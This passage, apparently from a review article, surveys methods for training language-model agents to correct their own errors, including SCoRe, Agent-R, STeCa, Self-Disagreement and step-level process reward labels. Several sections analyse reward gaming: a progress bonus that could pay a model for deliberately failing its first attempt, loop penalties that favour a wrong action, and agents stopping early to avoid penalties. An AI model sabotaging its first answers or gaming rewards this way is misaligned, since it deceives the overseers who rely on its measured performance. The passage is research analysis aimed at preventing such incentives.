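3. It adds one of ten handwritten reflections, such as a remark that the last steps were a mistake, and then the rest of a good attempt from the point where the two diverged.
4. The agent trains to produce the reflection and the good continuation. The bad steps serve only as context. It also trains on complete good attempts.
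5. The whole process repeats twice with the improved agent.

To test recovery, Yuan and colleagues cut off failed attempts by the original model, Llama-3.1-8B, at a random step and had each trained agent continue from there.

| Training | Average score from the start | Average score when continuing a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of good and bad attempts (a method called ETO) | 65.1 | 13.1 |
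| Reflection only at the end of the bad attempt | 62.4 | 35.7 |
| Agent-R | 70.7 | 46.8 |

Agent-R's recovery result is the best evidence in this group that correction can carry over to natural errors. General skill can't account for it, because the agent trained with ETO did almost as well as Agent-R when it began a task from the start but very badly when it continued from a failed attempt. An agent trained only on its own perfect attempts scored 10.8 on the recovery test. Agent-R also got stuck in repeated actions less often.

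Before training, the agent judged its first error to come 8 to 12 actions into a bad attempt, on average. After two rounds of training, it put the error 3 to 5 actions in. This could mean that the agent detects errors sooner, as Yuan and colleagues interpret it, or only that it has become quicker to call an action wrong.

*STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead identifies errors by measuring whether an action lowers the chance of success. The agent follows an expert's trajectory, then tries an action of its own. The method runs five continuations from there to estimate the chance of success, and flags the action if the estimate is lower than it was after the expert's previous action. GPT-4o receives the history, the flagged action and the expert's choice, and writes a thought that acknowledges the mistake and leads to the right action. The expert's remaining steps complete the record.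 The agent trains on everything from the thought onward, but not on the flagged action. It also trains on ordinary expert steps and on its own successes.

Five continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If an action leaves that chance at exactly 0.70, the estimate after the action will be lower than the one before it 36% of the time. The method must therefore "correct" many harmless actions, but it still worked. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 70.9% success on two sets of household tasks, compared with 63.2% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 68.6% with the best competing method. The quality of the reflections mattered, since the average fell to 68.0% when the agent wrote its own instead of using GPT-4o's.

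Wang and colleagues also started agents from histories that contained a flagged action. On unfamiliar tasks in one environment, STeCa achieved a relative improvement of 14.8% over the best competing method. Its results on familiar tasks are less informative because those histories came from STeCa's training data.

STeCa gives a correction more weight the further the agent's own attempt strayed from the corrected one. If this weight were used as a reward in live training, the agent would get more reward for repairing bigger mistakes, so it might learn to make them. That can't happen in STeCa, because the agent learns from fixed records and is never trained to produce the mistakes in them.

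Both methods leave out the repair, because they join a bad beginning to a continuation that started from the state before the error. In the web shop, such a record would show the wrong order's page, then a reflection, then a click on the right order, though that page has no link to it. The agent learns to switch to a better course of action, but it sees an undo action only if the good continuation happens to include one. This matters less in a household simulation, where the agent can walk to any cupboard from anywhere, than on a website or in a file system.

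*Agent-Reflex* (2026) compares successes and failures by different models on the same task, with the same disturbances, rather than using joined records. It condenses the differences into written advice on how to reflect. The agent has this advice only during training, and the method removes it from the stored inputs so that the agent learns to work without it.

Correction therefore carries over to natural errors, at least in simple environments, when the training errors come from the agent's own attempts. The tests are still somewhat generous, because their errors came from Llama before its training or from the agent that STeCa started with. A finished agent makes different errors, the ones that its training failed to remove. Collecting new records after each round narrows this gap, and Agent-R's score on the recovery test rose from 39.9 after one round to 46.8 after three. But each round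 of training changes the policy, so the records always come from an earlier version of the agent.

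## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to correct itself?

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of outdated records because the policy trains on mistakes it has only just made. Researchers often compare later self-correction methods with SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), a Google DeepMind method that first appeared in 2024. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe the final version in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They study a very simple form of recovery, in which a model answers a question, reads an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. The model doesn't know whether its first answer was right, so it must decide whether anything needs correcting. During training, a program checks both answers.

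### Why supervised training fell short

Before Gemini 1.5 Flash was trained to correct itself, its accuracy on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Accuracy fell because the model replaced far more right answers with wrong ones than the reverse.

Kumar and colleagues tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. STaR keeps the cases in which the model itself turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a right one from a different attempt at the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. The table includes SCoRe for comparison, and its last two columns show shares of all problems.

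| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

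The added examples stopped the STaR model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but they also halved its corrections. They stopped the Pair-SFT model from making either kind of change. Kumar and colleagues call this pattern "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give a good first answer and then repeat it with few or no edits.

The other failure was a mismatch between the errors in the training data and the errors the model itself made. As Pair-SFT went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, including attempts at problems it had not trained on, but worse at correcting the first attempts it now wrote itself.

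### Two stages of training

Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes the mismatch but does not prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, accuracy improved on both attempts, since the same weights produce both, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon learned to give the same answer twice. On the training problems, answering correctly and then repeating the answer gets the same reward as correcting a mistake, so the reward does not favor learning to correct.

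SCoRe therefore trains in two stages:

1. The reward depends only on the second attempt, and a penalty holds the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point. Since the model can't improve its first answer much, it can earn more only by improving on that answer.
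2. The reward covers both attempts, and the second attempt also earns a progress bonus that depends on whether it did better or worse than the first. A much weaker KL penalty remains on both.

On MATH, the trained model's second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than its first, whereas the original model's second attempt was 11.2 points less accurate. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers. The share of wrong first answers that were corrected rose from about one in ten to one in seven.

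SCoRe taught more actual repair in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short Python tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. The trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, while the original model's rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. The trained model corrected a wrong answer on 15.2% of the problems, up from 7.9%, and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 3.0%, down from 4.9%. Pair-SFT did almost as well as SCoRe at fixing faulty programs by a different model (59.8% against 60.6%), but its second attempts at HumanEval were worse than its first, another sign of the same mismatch.

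Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the results on MATH:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
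| No first attempts from the current model | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |

With 500 problems, the standard error of SCoRe's 4.4-point gain is about 1.2 points. The gain is very likely real, but the versions that still gained about two points could differ from the full method by chance. The clearest result, in the last row, is that self-correction nearly disappeared without first attempts from the current model. This supports the view that a model must practise on its own mistakes.

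A model may stop correcting itself after further training, even with the bonus in place. Kumar and colleagues extended the first stage to three attempts for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Its scores on successive attempts at MATH were 16.6%, 18.4% and 23.2% after that stage, and 23.0%, 24.0% and 24.0% after the second. The second stage moved nearly all of the improvement into the first attempt, which gives the user the right answer sooner but left little self-correction to observe.

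Self-correction can also use computing time better than more sampling. With 32 solutions per problem, Gemini gained 7.4 points when it wrote them all independently and took the most common answer. It gained 10.5 points when it wrote 16 and revised each once.

### The progress bonus

In the second stage, each attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Writing these scores as $r_1$ and $r_2$, the second attempt also earns the bonus

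$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Kumar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, which gives these rewards, leaving out the KL penalty:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second, with bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

A model earns the highest total reward by failing and then correcting itself. Suppose training credited that total to both attempts, as GRPO would if it treated them as one trajectory. If four trajectories earned 2, 2, 11 and 0, their advantages would be −0.41, −0.41, +1.70 and −0.88. Training would make the first two trajectories less likely, even though they were right on both attempts, and would reinforce the wrong first answer in the third.

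The model wouldn't need to be very good at correction to gain from this. If it always kept its right answers, a wrong first attempt would get more reward on average than a right one once the model could correct more than 2/11 (18%) of its wrong attempts. The model trained on code corrected 32% of its wrong first attempts at HumanEval. It would presumably correct a larger share of its mistakes on problems it already knew how to solve.

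SCoRe avoids this incentive because it doesn't credit the sum. An appendix to the paper states that the tokens of the first attempt receive only that attempt's own correctness reward, and that the bonus applies only to the second. In the language of reinforcement learning, the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much later rewards count towards the credit for an earlier action, is zero. In general, the first attempt's credit would be

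$$r_1 + \gamma\left[r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)\right]$$

When the second attempt is right, the total return is $1+\gamma$ if the first attempt was also right and $\gamma(1+\alpha)$ if it was wrong. Failing first therefore gives a higher return when $\gamma\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha$ at 10, this would be true for any discount factor $\gamma$ above 0.1.

Kumar and colleagues tried letting credit flow back, with $\gamma$ at 0.8 and $\alpha$ at 1. Training collapsed to repeating the first answer, as it had without the bonus. But $\gamma\alpha$ was only 0.8, so a right first answer still earned more than a wrong one (1.8 against 1.6). The experiment doesn't show what would happen if credit flowed back and the bonus were large.

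*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) warns that rewarding the difference between attempts may lead a model to make its first answer worse on purpose, and presents the KL penalty as SCoRe's way of preventing this. The penalty probably helps, since it penalizes any large change to the first attempt. But Kumar and colleagues introduce the strong version of the penalty to prevent collapse, and use it only in the stage without the improvement bonus. When the bonus applies, the main protection is the separate reward for the first attempt, which is 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong.

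First-attempt accuracy shows no sign of sabotage. It rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on MATH and fell by 1.3 points on HumanEval, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

The separate credit also limits what the bonus can do, because the model can't change its first score while writing its second attempt. After a wrong first answer, a right second answer earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. After a right first answer, the rewards are 1 and −10. The difference is 11 in both cases, and on average only the difference in reward between the available actions affects training. The bonus therefore has the same average effect as rewarding any right second answer with 11 instead of 1. It makes the second attempt matter more than the first, but it gives the model no more incentive to correct a wrong answer than to keep a right one. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, describe the bonus as emphasizing only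 changes in correctness.

This solution is hard to apply to agents. SCoRe can reward each attempt separately because each is a complete answer that a program can mark. In the web shop, opening the list of orders is valuable only for what the agent can do afterwards, so with a discount factor of zero the agent would get no credit for it. Training for agents has to credit actions for later rewards, but a large recovery bonus would then also reward the mistake that made the recovery possible.

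### Another try after a wrong answer

A simpler approach is to give the model more attempts. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 8,000 questions. For each question, they randomly chose how many attempts to allow, from one to five, and told the model the number. A right answer ended the exchange. After a wrong answer, they told the model it was wrong and let it try again if it had attempts left.

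They gave a right answer a reward of 1, however many attempts it took. A wrong answer in the correct format received −0.5, and anything else received −1. They describe early attempts as free of penalty, although their formula adds up the rewards from all attempts, which would subtract 0.5 for each wrong answer in the correct format. On either reading, there is no bonus for recovering from an error, so a model that fails first never earns more than one that succeeds at once. Repeating a wrong answer also earns nothing, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to keep repeating itself.

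The model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.6% with one attempt to 52.5% with two and 53.8% with four. A comparison model trained on single attempts improved only from 42.3% to 43.2% with a second attempt. The extra attempt alone therefore explains little of the gain, and the model learned to use the feedback that its answer was wrong.

Chung and colleagues also report slightly better accuracy on the first attempt, which they attribute to broader exploration during training. The evidence for this improvement is weak. The multi-attempt model averaged 45.4% across the benchmarks and the comparison model 43.5%, but the comparison model did better on the two largest benchmarks. The multi-attempt model's advantage came from two small competition sets, where it amounted to about six problems in total.

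This is an easier task than SCoRe's. The model never has to detect its own error, and it can't change a right answer to a wrong one because the exchange ends once it answers correctly. Some agents get similar feedback, such as a coding agent whose tests fail. But an agent that opens the wrong customer's order gets no error message.

### Keeping right answers under challenge

Without reliable feedback, a model must also learn when not to correct itself. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tested this on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. They trained each model with SCoRe and, for comparison, with several other methods on the same data. Each trained model answered 327 questions. A challenger, usually another language model, then argued against each answer and proposed its own, and the model gave a final answer. There were 17 challengers, including the model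 itself.

Both "keeps" and "gives up" in the table measure how often the model ended on the right answer. "Keeps" covers cases where the model had been right and the challenger was wrong, and "gives up" covers cases where the model had been wrong and the challenger was right.

| Training | Qwen: keeps a right answer | Qwen: gives up a wrong answer | Gemma: keeps a right answer | Gemma: gives up a wrong answer |
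|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 53.3% | 84.1% | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 50.0% | 83.6% | 21.1% | 92.8% |
| Revising its own answer | 48.5% | 86.3% | 23.4% | 93.2% |
| Judging its own answer, then revising | 49.6% | 86.3% | 26.4% | 92.1% |
| SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% | 28.9% | 90.2% |
| Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% | 89.5% | 55.4% |

The original Gemma model accepted most objections whether they were right or wrong, and SCoRe hardly changed that. This doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues' results, because SCoRe trains a model to look for its own errors and never shows it an opposing argument. The retraining was also short, at 250 steps for Qwen and 100 for Gemma, compared with 3,000 larger steps for the original mathematics model. The retraining raised Qwen's first-answer accuracy on nine public benchmarks from 53.3% to 55.3%, but what the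 model learned about answering and revising did not carry over to judging objections.

Rewarding only corrections could make this surrender worse. If training rewarded a model only for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the model would lose no reward by giving up a right answer, and its best policy would be to accept every objection that might be correct. A recovery bonus for an agent has the same weakness. If the agent in the web shop earned a bonus every time it went back to the list, it would also earn one for leaving the right order, which lowers its chance of success from 0.80 to 0.70.

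A reward for the final answer alone doesn't have this bias, but it doesn't distinguish a model that stays right from one that gives up a right answer and later returns to it. Abbasloo and Cheng write that accuracy-only training increasingly produces the second pattern, but they measured only how often a model gives up a right answer when challenged, not whether it would later return to it. Over 290 steps of training Qwen on single answers, first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, and the rate of giving up right answers rose from 31.8% to 38.9%. Individual checkpoints varied a lot, but the upward trend across 30 of them, about 1.3 points per hundred steps, was statistically clear.

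Their own method, Self-Disagreement, makes the model practise the decision. The model answers a question, then argues against its answer in a separate context without seeing the reference solution. It then rules on whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer. Training doesn't reward the opposing argument, so the model can't earn more by making its objections weaker. The main rewards are:

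- 1 for a right first answer
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if both the first answer and the opposing answer were wrong
- 0.4 for a correct ruling
- −0.5 for giving up a right answer
- −0.5 for ending on a wrong answer after rejecting a correct objection

The two penalties are equal so that the model does best by siding with whichever answer is more likely to be right. When exactly one side is right and the model's final answer follows its ruling, there are two cases. If the model was right, holding its position earns 2.4 and surrendering earns 0.5. If the challenger was right, yielding earns 1.4 and refusing earns −0.5. The correct decision earns 1.9 more in both cases. Without the penalty for stubbornness, yielding correctly would earn only 1.4 more than refusing, so the model would do better to keep an answer with as little as a 43% chance of being right. Without the penalty for surrender,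 the model would be biased toward yielding.

When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2, Qwen, as expected, kept right answers 5.3 points less often and gave up wrong ones 6.5 points more often. The average of the two rates barely changed. The penalties can therefore make a model more or less likely to change its answer, but they may not make it better at recognizing when it should.

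Self-Disagreement raised final accuracy in the challenge test from 63.5% to 75.8% for Qwen and from 52.1% to 67.4% for Gemma. Part of the gain comes from the models keeping their answers more often, which helps Qwen in particular because it was right and its challenger wrong more than twice as often as the reverse. To separate this effect from better judgment, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version of a model the same first answers and objections. Judgment improved modestly for Qwen, whose average of the keeping and yielding rates rose from 68.7% to 73.8%, and a great deal for Gemma, whose average rose from 59.0% to 76.2%. With SCoRe, the averages were 68.9% for Qwen and 62.5% for Gemma.

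Unlike SCoRe, Self-Disagreement gives both answers credit for the whole exchange, so the reward sizes must remove any advantage from failing first. A model that is right throughout and rules correctly earns 2.4. One that starts wrong earns at most 1.4 if the challenger is right, and at most 2.4 if both sides are wrong and it finds the answer itself. A deliberate error can therefore earn as much as an honest success, but no more. That leaves little margin, given that Abbasloo and Cheng have seen models spoil their first answers in their own code.

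## How do step labels score what an agent does after an error?

A program can't grade a click on "back" the way it can grade a finished answer, so a developer who wants to reward an agent's individual steps needs a rule for labelling them right or wrong. The common rules label steps before the first error in mostly the same way, but they differ on the steps after it, which include every repair.

The table applies ten rules to a successful attempt in the web shop. The customer gave an order number, so opening the wrong order was a mistake rather than exploration. A plus marks a step as right, a minus marks it as wrong, and 0 means neither credit nor blame. "None" means the step gets no label.

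| Rule | Open the list | Open the wrong order | Go back | Open the right order | Save the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label steps up to the first error | + | − | none | none | none |
| Label the whole attempt so far | + | − | − | − | − |
| Match a demonstration by position | + | − | − | none | none |
| Match a demonstration by page | + | − | none | + | + |
| Penalize returning to an earlier page | 0 | 0 | − | 0 | 0 |
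| Keep the steps before the first redundant one | + | none | none | none | none |
| Credit corrections | + | − | + | + | + |
| Run the agent onward and look for any success | + | + | + | + | + |
| The same, ignoring successes that needed a correction | + | − | + | + | + |
| Charge the errors that the agent finds in its own attempt | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only three of the ten rules give going back a plus, and one of those also gives a plus to the wrong click.

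### Stopping at the first error

Step labels came to agents from mathematics. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, released in 2023, contains about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to mathematics problems. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond the First Error* that process reward models usually learn from an incorrect solution only up to its first wrong step. This made sense when models wrote short solutions and rarely noticed their mistakes, because a wrong step usually invalidated everything after it.

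In the web shop, the wrong click gets a negative label and the steps after it get none. A reward model trained on such data has no labelled examples of an agent repairing an error, so it has to extrapolate from other steps to score a repair.

To test existing process reward models, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. Solutions in the first set contained no errors, while those in the second contained errors that later steps corrected. The researchers then used three process reward models to classify each solution as correct or incorrect.

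| Process reward model | Accuracy on error-free solutions | Accuracy on self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The weakest model rejected nearly three quarters of the solutions that included a self-correction. These models clearly score such solutions too low. The test doesn't compare them with solutions whose errors were left uncorrected, so the models might still score a corrected error higher than an uncorrected one.

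A stricter definition appears in Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They label the whole solution up to a given step, called a prefix, instead of the step itself. If $y_t$ is 1 when the first $t$ steps contain an error and 0 when they don't, then

$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t$$

because adding steps to a solution can't remove an error it already contains. In the web shop, every prefix from the second step onward includes the wrong click, so even saving the address on the right order gets a minus.

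Jia and colleagues use this definition to train a process reward model without step labels. They assume that a solution reaches the right answer exactly when all of its steps are right, and the model learns to identify the steps that caused a wrong answer. A repaired error breaks this assumption because the attempt contains a mistake and still succeeds. They therefore restrict their main analysis to reasoning without self-correction, and treat backtracking separately through what they call a simple conceptual transformation.

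Both definitions work well for finding the first error. When used as rewards, though, they give an agent on the wrong order's page no reason to go back rather than continue, because the two actions get the same label or no label.

### Matching a demonstration

A developer who has a recording of the task done correctly can compare the agent's steps with it. In the web shop, the recording has three actions: open the list, open the right order, and save the address. It doesn't include going back, because the demonstrator made no mistakes.

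Comparing the agent's actions with the demonstrator's by position gives absurd results. The agent's third action is going back, while the demonstrator's is saving the address, so the repair counts as an error. The agent's last two actions have no counterpart in the demonstration. The agent therefore gets credit for only one of its five steps, even though it completes the task.

Comparing actions by page works much better. On the list, the agent's first choice differs from the demonstrator's, but its second choice matches. The agent also matches the demonstrator when it saves the address. Only the repair has no label, because the demonstrator never visited the wrong order's page. A developer could fill this gap with demonstrations that start from mistakes.

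*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this kind to train an agent that operates desktop software such as the image editor GIMP. The reference actions are those from the agent's own earlier attempts that a judging model marked as correct. For each one, the method returns to the recorded state, samples several new actions and scores each by its similarity to the reference. A new action earns 1 point if it is the same type, such as a click, and up to 1 more for details such as how close the click lands to the reference click. Going back could be a reference action if the judge marked it as correct. But if the reference used a button, an agent that went back with a keyboard shortcut would lose points for an equally good repair.

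Comparing by page also requires a way to decide when two pages are the same. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains web agents on recorded attempts and merges matching pages from different attempts into a tree. It treats two pages as the same if their web addresses match and either the screenshots are identical or the agent has taken consistent actions since the address last changed. When Chen and colleagues labelled every step with the outcome of its attempt, 39% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another conflicted, because the same action on the same page had led to success in one attempt and failure in another. With labels from the tree, the success rate of one training method rose from 27.1% to 34.4% on the first dataset and from 72.9% to 77.6% on the second.

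Merging does lose what the agent learned from the detour, since the list of orders looks the same before and after it.

### Penalties for going in circles

Agents often get stuck in loops, so some rules penalize returning to an earlier state. In the tree that Chen and colleagues build, a correction appears as a loop. They present this as an advantage of the tree, but their reward also subtracts 1 whenever it detects a loop. The full reward for an action is

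$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{red}} + \alpha R_{\text{subgoal}}$$

Of the first two terms, one is 1 if the action has its expected effect on the page, and the other is 1 if the action is in a valid format. $R_{\text{red}}$ is −1 for a loop and 0 otherwise. The last term measures progress as the length of the shortest route to the goal divided by the sum of the steps taken so far and the fewest steps still needed. Its weight $\alpha$ is between 2 and 5.

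The shortest route in the web shop has three steps. After the wrong click, the agent has taken two steps and needs three more, so its progress is 3/5. After going back, it has taken three and needs two more, so its progress is still 3/5. The repair therefore scores 2 for being effective and valid, plus $0.6\alpha$ for progress, minus 1 for completing a loop.

Suppose the agent instead saves the new address on the wrong order. Also suppose that in another recorded attempt, the agent recovered from this error in four steps by restoring the old address, going back, opening the right order and saving. Progress is then 3/7, or 0.43.

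| Action on the wrong order's page | Reward with α = 2 | Reward with α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Go back | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Save the new address there | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Saving the address on the wrong order scores higher than the repair for every value of $\alpha$ in its range. TGPO trains the agent to prefer the higher-scoring action on each page, so the agent would learn to make the wrong save. This result depends on at least one recorded attempt having recovered from the wrong save. Otherwise, the save's progress term would presumably be zero, and going back would score higher. The result also assumes that the penalty applies to the action that completes the loop.

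Agents trained with TGPO completed 38.4% of the tasks on real websites, compared with 34.0% for the standard preference-training method, and took fewer redundant steps (2.52 per task against 2.88). But Chen and colleagues didn't test the loop penalty by itself, and they don't report how many of the avoided steps were useless and how many were repairs.

Sun and colleagues deal with redundancy by discarding steps. Their judging model looks at the screenshots from a whole attempt and reports whether it succeeded, where the first error was and where redundant steps began. The labels follow from this report:

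- In a success without redundant steps, every action is correct.
- In a success with redundant steps, only the actions before the first redundant one are correct. The rest get no label.
- In a failure, the actions before the first error are correct and the error is wrong. The rest get no label.

If the judge decides that the redundancy in the web shop began with the wrong click, the agent learns only to open the list, and not to save the address, which it also did correctly. If the judge decides that the redundancy began when the agent went back, the wrong click gets a positive label.

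This method still raised the average success rate on five desktop programs from 11.3% to 34.5%, so labels that ignore recovery can be very useful. Penalizing errors contributed little. It raised success on one program from 34.8% to 37.7%, and quadrupling the penalty's weight lowered success to 23.1%. None of these figures measures how well the agent recovers from mistakes.

### Crediting the correction

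Yang and colleagues add two rules for the steps after an error:

- **Error propagation:** a step that builds on an earlier mistake, without correcting it or trying a new approach, is also wrong.
- **Error cessation:** a step that corrects the mistake, or begins a new approach free of errors, is right.

Under these labels, an agent that has opened the wrong order's page gets a plus for going back and a minus for pressing on. Labels that stop at the first error don't distinguish between these two choices.

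A reasoning model applied the rules to solutions of competition mathematics problems, and Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on the resulting 1.7 million samples. They tested it against five other models on 800 solutions labelled by OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the next best. This comparison favours the new model, because the others were trained on labels that followed different rules for steps after an error.

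A fairer test is whether the model picks better solutions. When it chose from 64 solutions to each of 500 problems, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best model. On a smaller, harder set, it tied for first at 26.7%. When the models instead chose among eight candidates at every step, its lead on the 500 problems shrank to one percentage point, 75.0% against 74.0%.

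The rule could go wrong when the labels are used to train a policy, which none of these tests does. If every right step earned 1 and every wrong step 0, the attempt with the detour would earn 4 and the direct attempt 3. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem when choosing between solutions because they rank each one by the score of its last step rather than the total.

### Labels for agents that use tools

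AgentProcessBench, the set of 8,509 labelled agent steps from Fan and colleagues, applies similar rules to agents that search the web, call functions and talk to customers. Each step gets one of three labels:

- **+1** if it is correct and advances the task. Noticing an earlier error and taking suitable action to correct it is one of the listed examples.
- **0** if it is reasonable but has little effect. This covers failures outside the agent's control, such as a valid web address that returns a 404 error ("not found").
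- **−1** if it is wrong or harmful. Examples are inventing evidence, breaking a policy, and repeating a failed action without a real change of strategy.

After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1. The −1 labels stop only when the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves on to a part of the task that the error doesn't affect. If the agent in the shop carries on for three steps after its error before going back, it gets −1 four times and then +1. Rewarding an agent this way gives it an incentive to notice its mistakes early.

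The labels also create two other unwanted incentives. The −1 for the wrong click and the +1 for going back cancel out, so the attempt with the detour scores 3, the same as the direct one. And an agent that gives up after a mistake avoids a −1 for every further step. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, which completed the fewest tasks of the five agents in the data, had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to stop early on hard tasks.

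The labels also treat retries too strictly. Under the instructions for the labelling models, repeating a failed action without a meaningful change typically moves the label from 0 to −1. This penalizes repeating the same call after a temporary server failure, which is the right response, so an agent trained on these labels could learn to alter a correct call for no reason.

People can apply the labels fairly consistently. Two experts independently labelled each of the 1,000 attempts and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. The experts had seen labels suggested by three language models, which could have raised their agreement. A separate group labelled 100 of the attempts without suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of the steps.

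Models do less well. The best of the 20 that Fan and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended thinking, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first error, or that there was none, in 65.8% of attempts. The two models they analysed closely gave +1 too often, which suggests that they would credit some failed repairs. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. The experts' definition of +1 includes corrections, while the models' definition mentions them only as a way to end the blame for an error.

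Newer models may be more accurate, and reinforcement learning on 800 of the labelled attempts raised one model's accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether it helps to continue the blame after an error. Three models labelled the steps of eight attempts at each task in GAIA, a set of research questions, and the labels helped to choose one attempt per task. Without the continuing blame, the share of right answers fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with one labelling model and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with the third. These percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, so the changes amount to seven, three and two tasks, and only the change of seven is much evidence that the rule helps.

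### Labels from running the agent onward

Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate step labels by Monte Carlo sampling, as STeCa does. A model continues from each step several times, and the step's label can be the share of continuations that succeed, or "right" if at least one succeeds.

The second version is very lenient towards errors that an agent can repair. The agent in the shop succeeds 40% of the time after opening the wrong order. With eight continuations, the chance of at least one success is

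$$1 - 0.6^8 = 0.98$$

The wrong click therefore almost always gets a plus. Even continuing in the wrong order, which succeeds only one time in ten, gets a plus 57% of the time. This method labels more mistakes as right as the agent gets better at repairing them.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. A language model reads each successful continuation and decides whether a later step explicitly revised or rejected the step being labelled. If so, that continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the shop, an agent can complete the task after the wrong click only by leaving the wrong order, so a perfect judge would count every success as a failure for the click, and the click would get a minus. Going back keeps its plus because no later step reverses it.

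Xie and colleagues compared the labels with human ones from PRM800K, using seven different models to generate the continuations. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the F1 score rose by 3 to 16 points. Training a process reward model on the corrected labels also raised its average F1 score for finding errors, from 30.4% to 44.3% across four sets of problems. A second stage, in which the model replaces labels that differ sharply from its own predictions, raised this score to 57.4%. But this benchmark tests only whether the model finds the first error in each solution, so it doesn't measure whether the model labels repairs correctly.

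The practical benefit was smaller. When the final model chose among eight solutions, it was right 75.9% of the time, up from 71.5% with uncorrected labels. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8%.

The correction also discards information about whether the agent can recover from a mistake. Xie and colleagues argue that whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. That is reasonable for finding mistakes, but when training an agent, it matters how much harm a mistake does, which depends on whether the agent can repair it. With the correction, a wrong click that the agent can reverse in one step gets the same label as one that sends a parcel to the wrong address.

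The share of continuations that succeed preserves this information, and a reward equal to the change in that share from one step to the next would credit the repair.

These shares take a lot of compute to estimate and depend on the model that produces them. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU-hours to label nearly a million steps with eight continuations each. Labels from two different models matched on only 79% of the steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions. A process reward model trained on sampled labels chose the right answer from 64 solutions 76.0% of the time, compared with 78.6% for one trained on the same solutions with the error-cessation labels.

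### Agents that diagnose their own errors

A newer approach asks the agent to find its own mistakes after each attempt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, combine these diagnoses with the outcome reward. After some initial training on diagnoses by a stronger model, the method works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task several times. It then reads each finished attempt, along with the outcome, and lists its errors. Each entry gives the type of error, the step and an exact quotation from that step.
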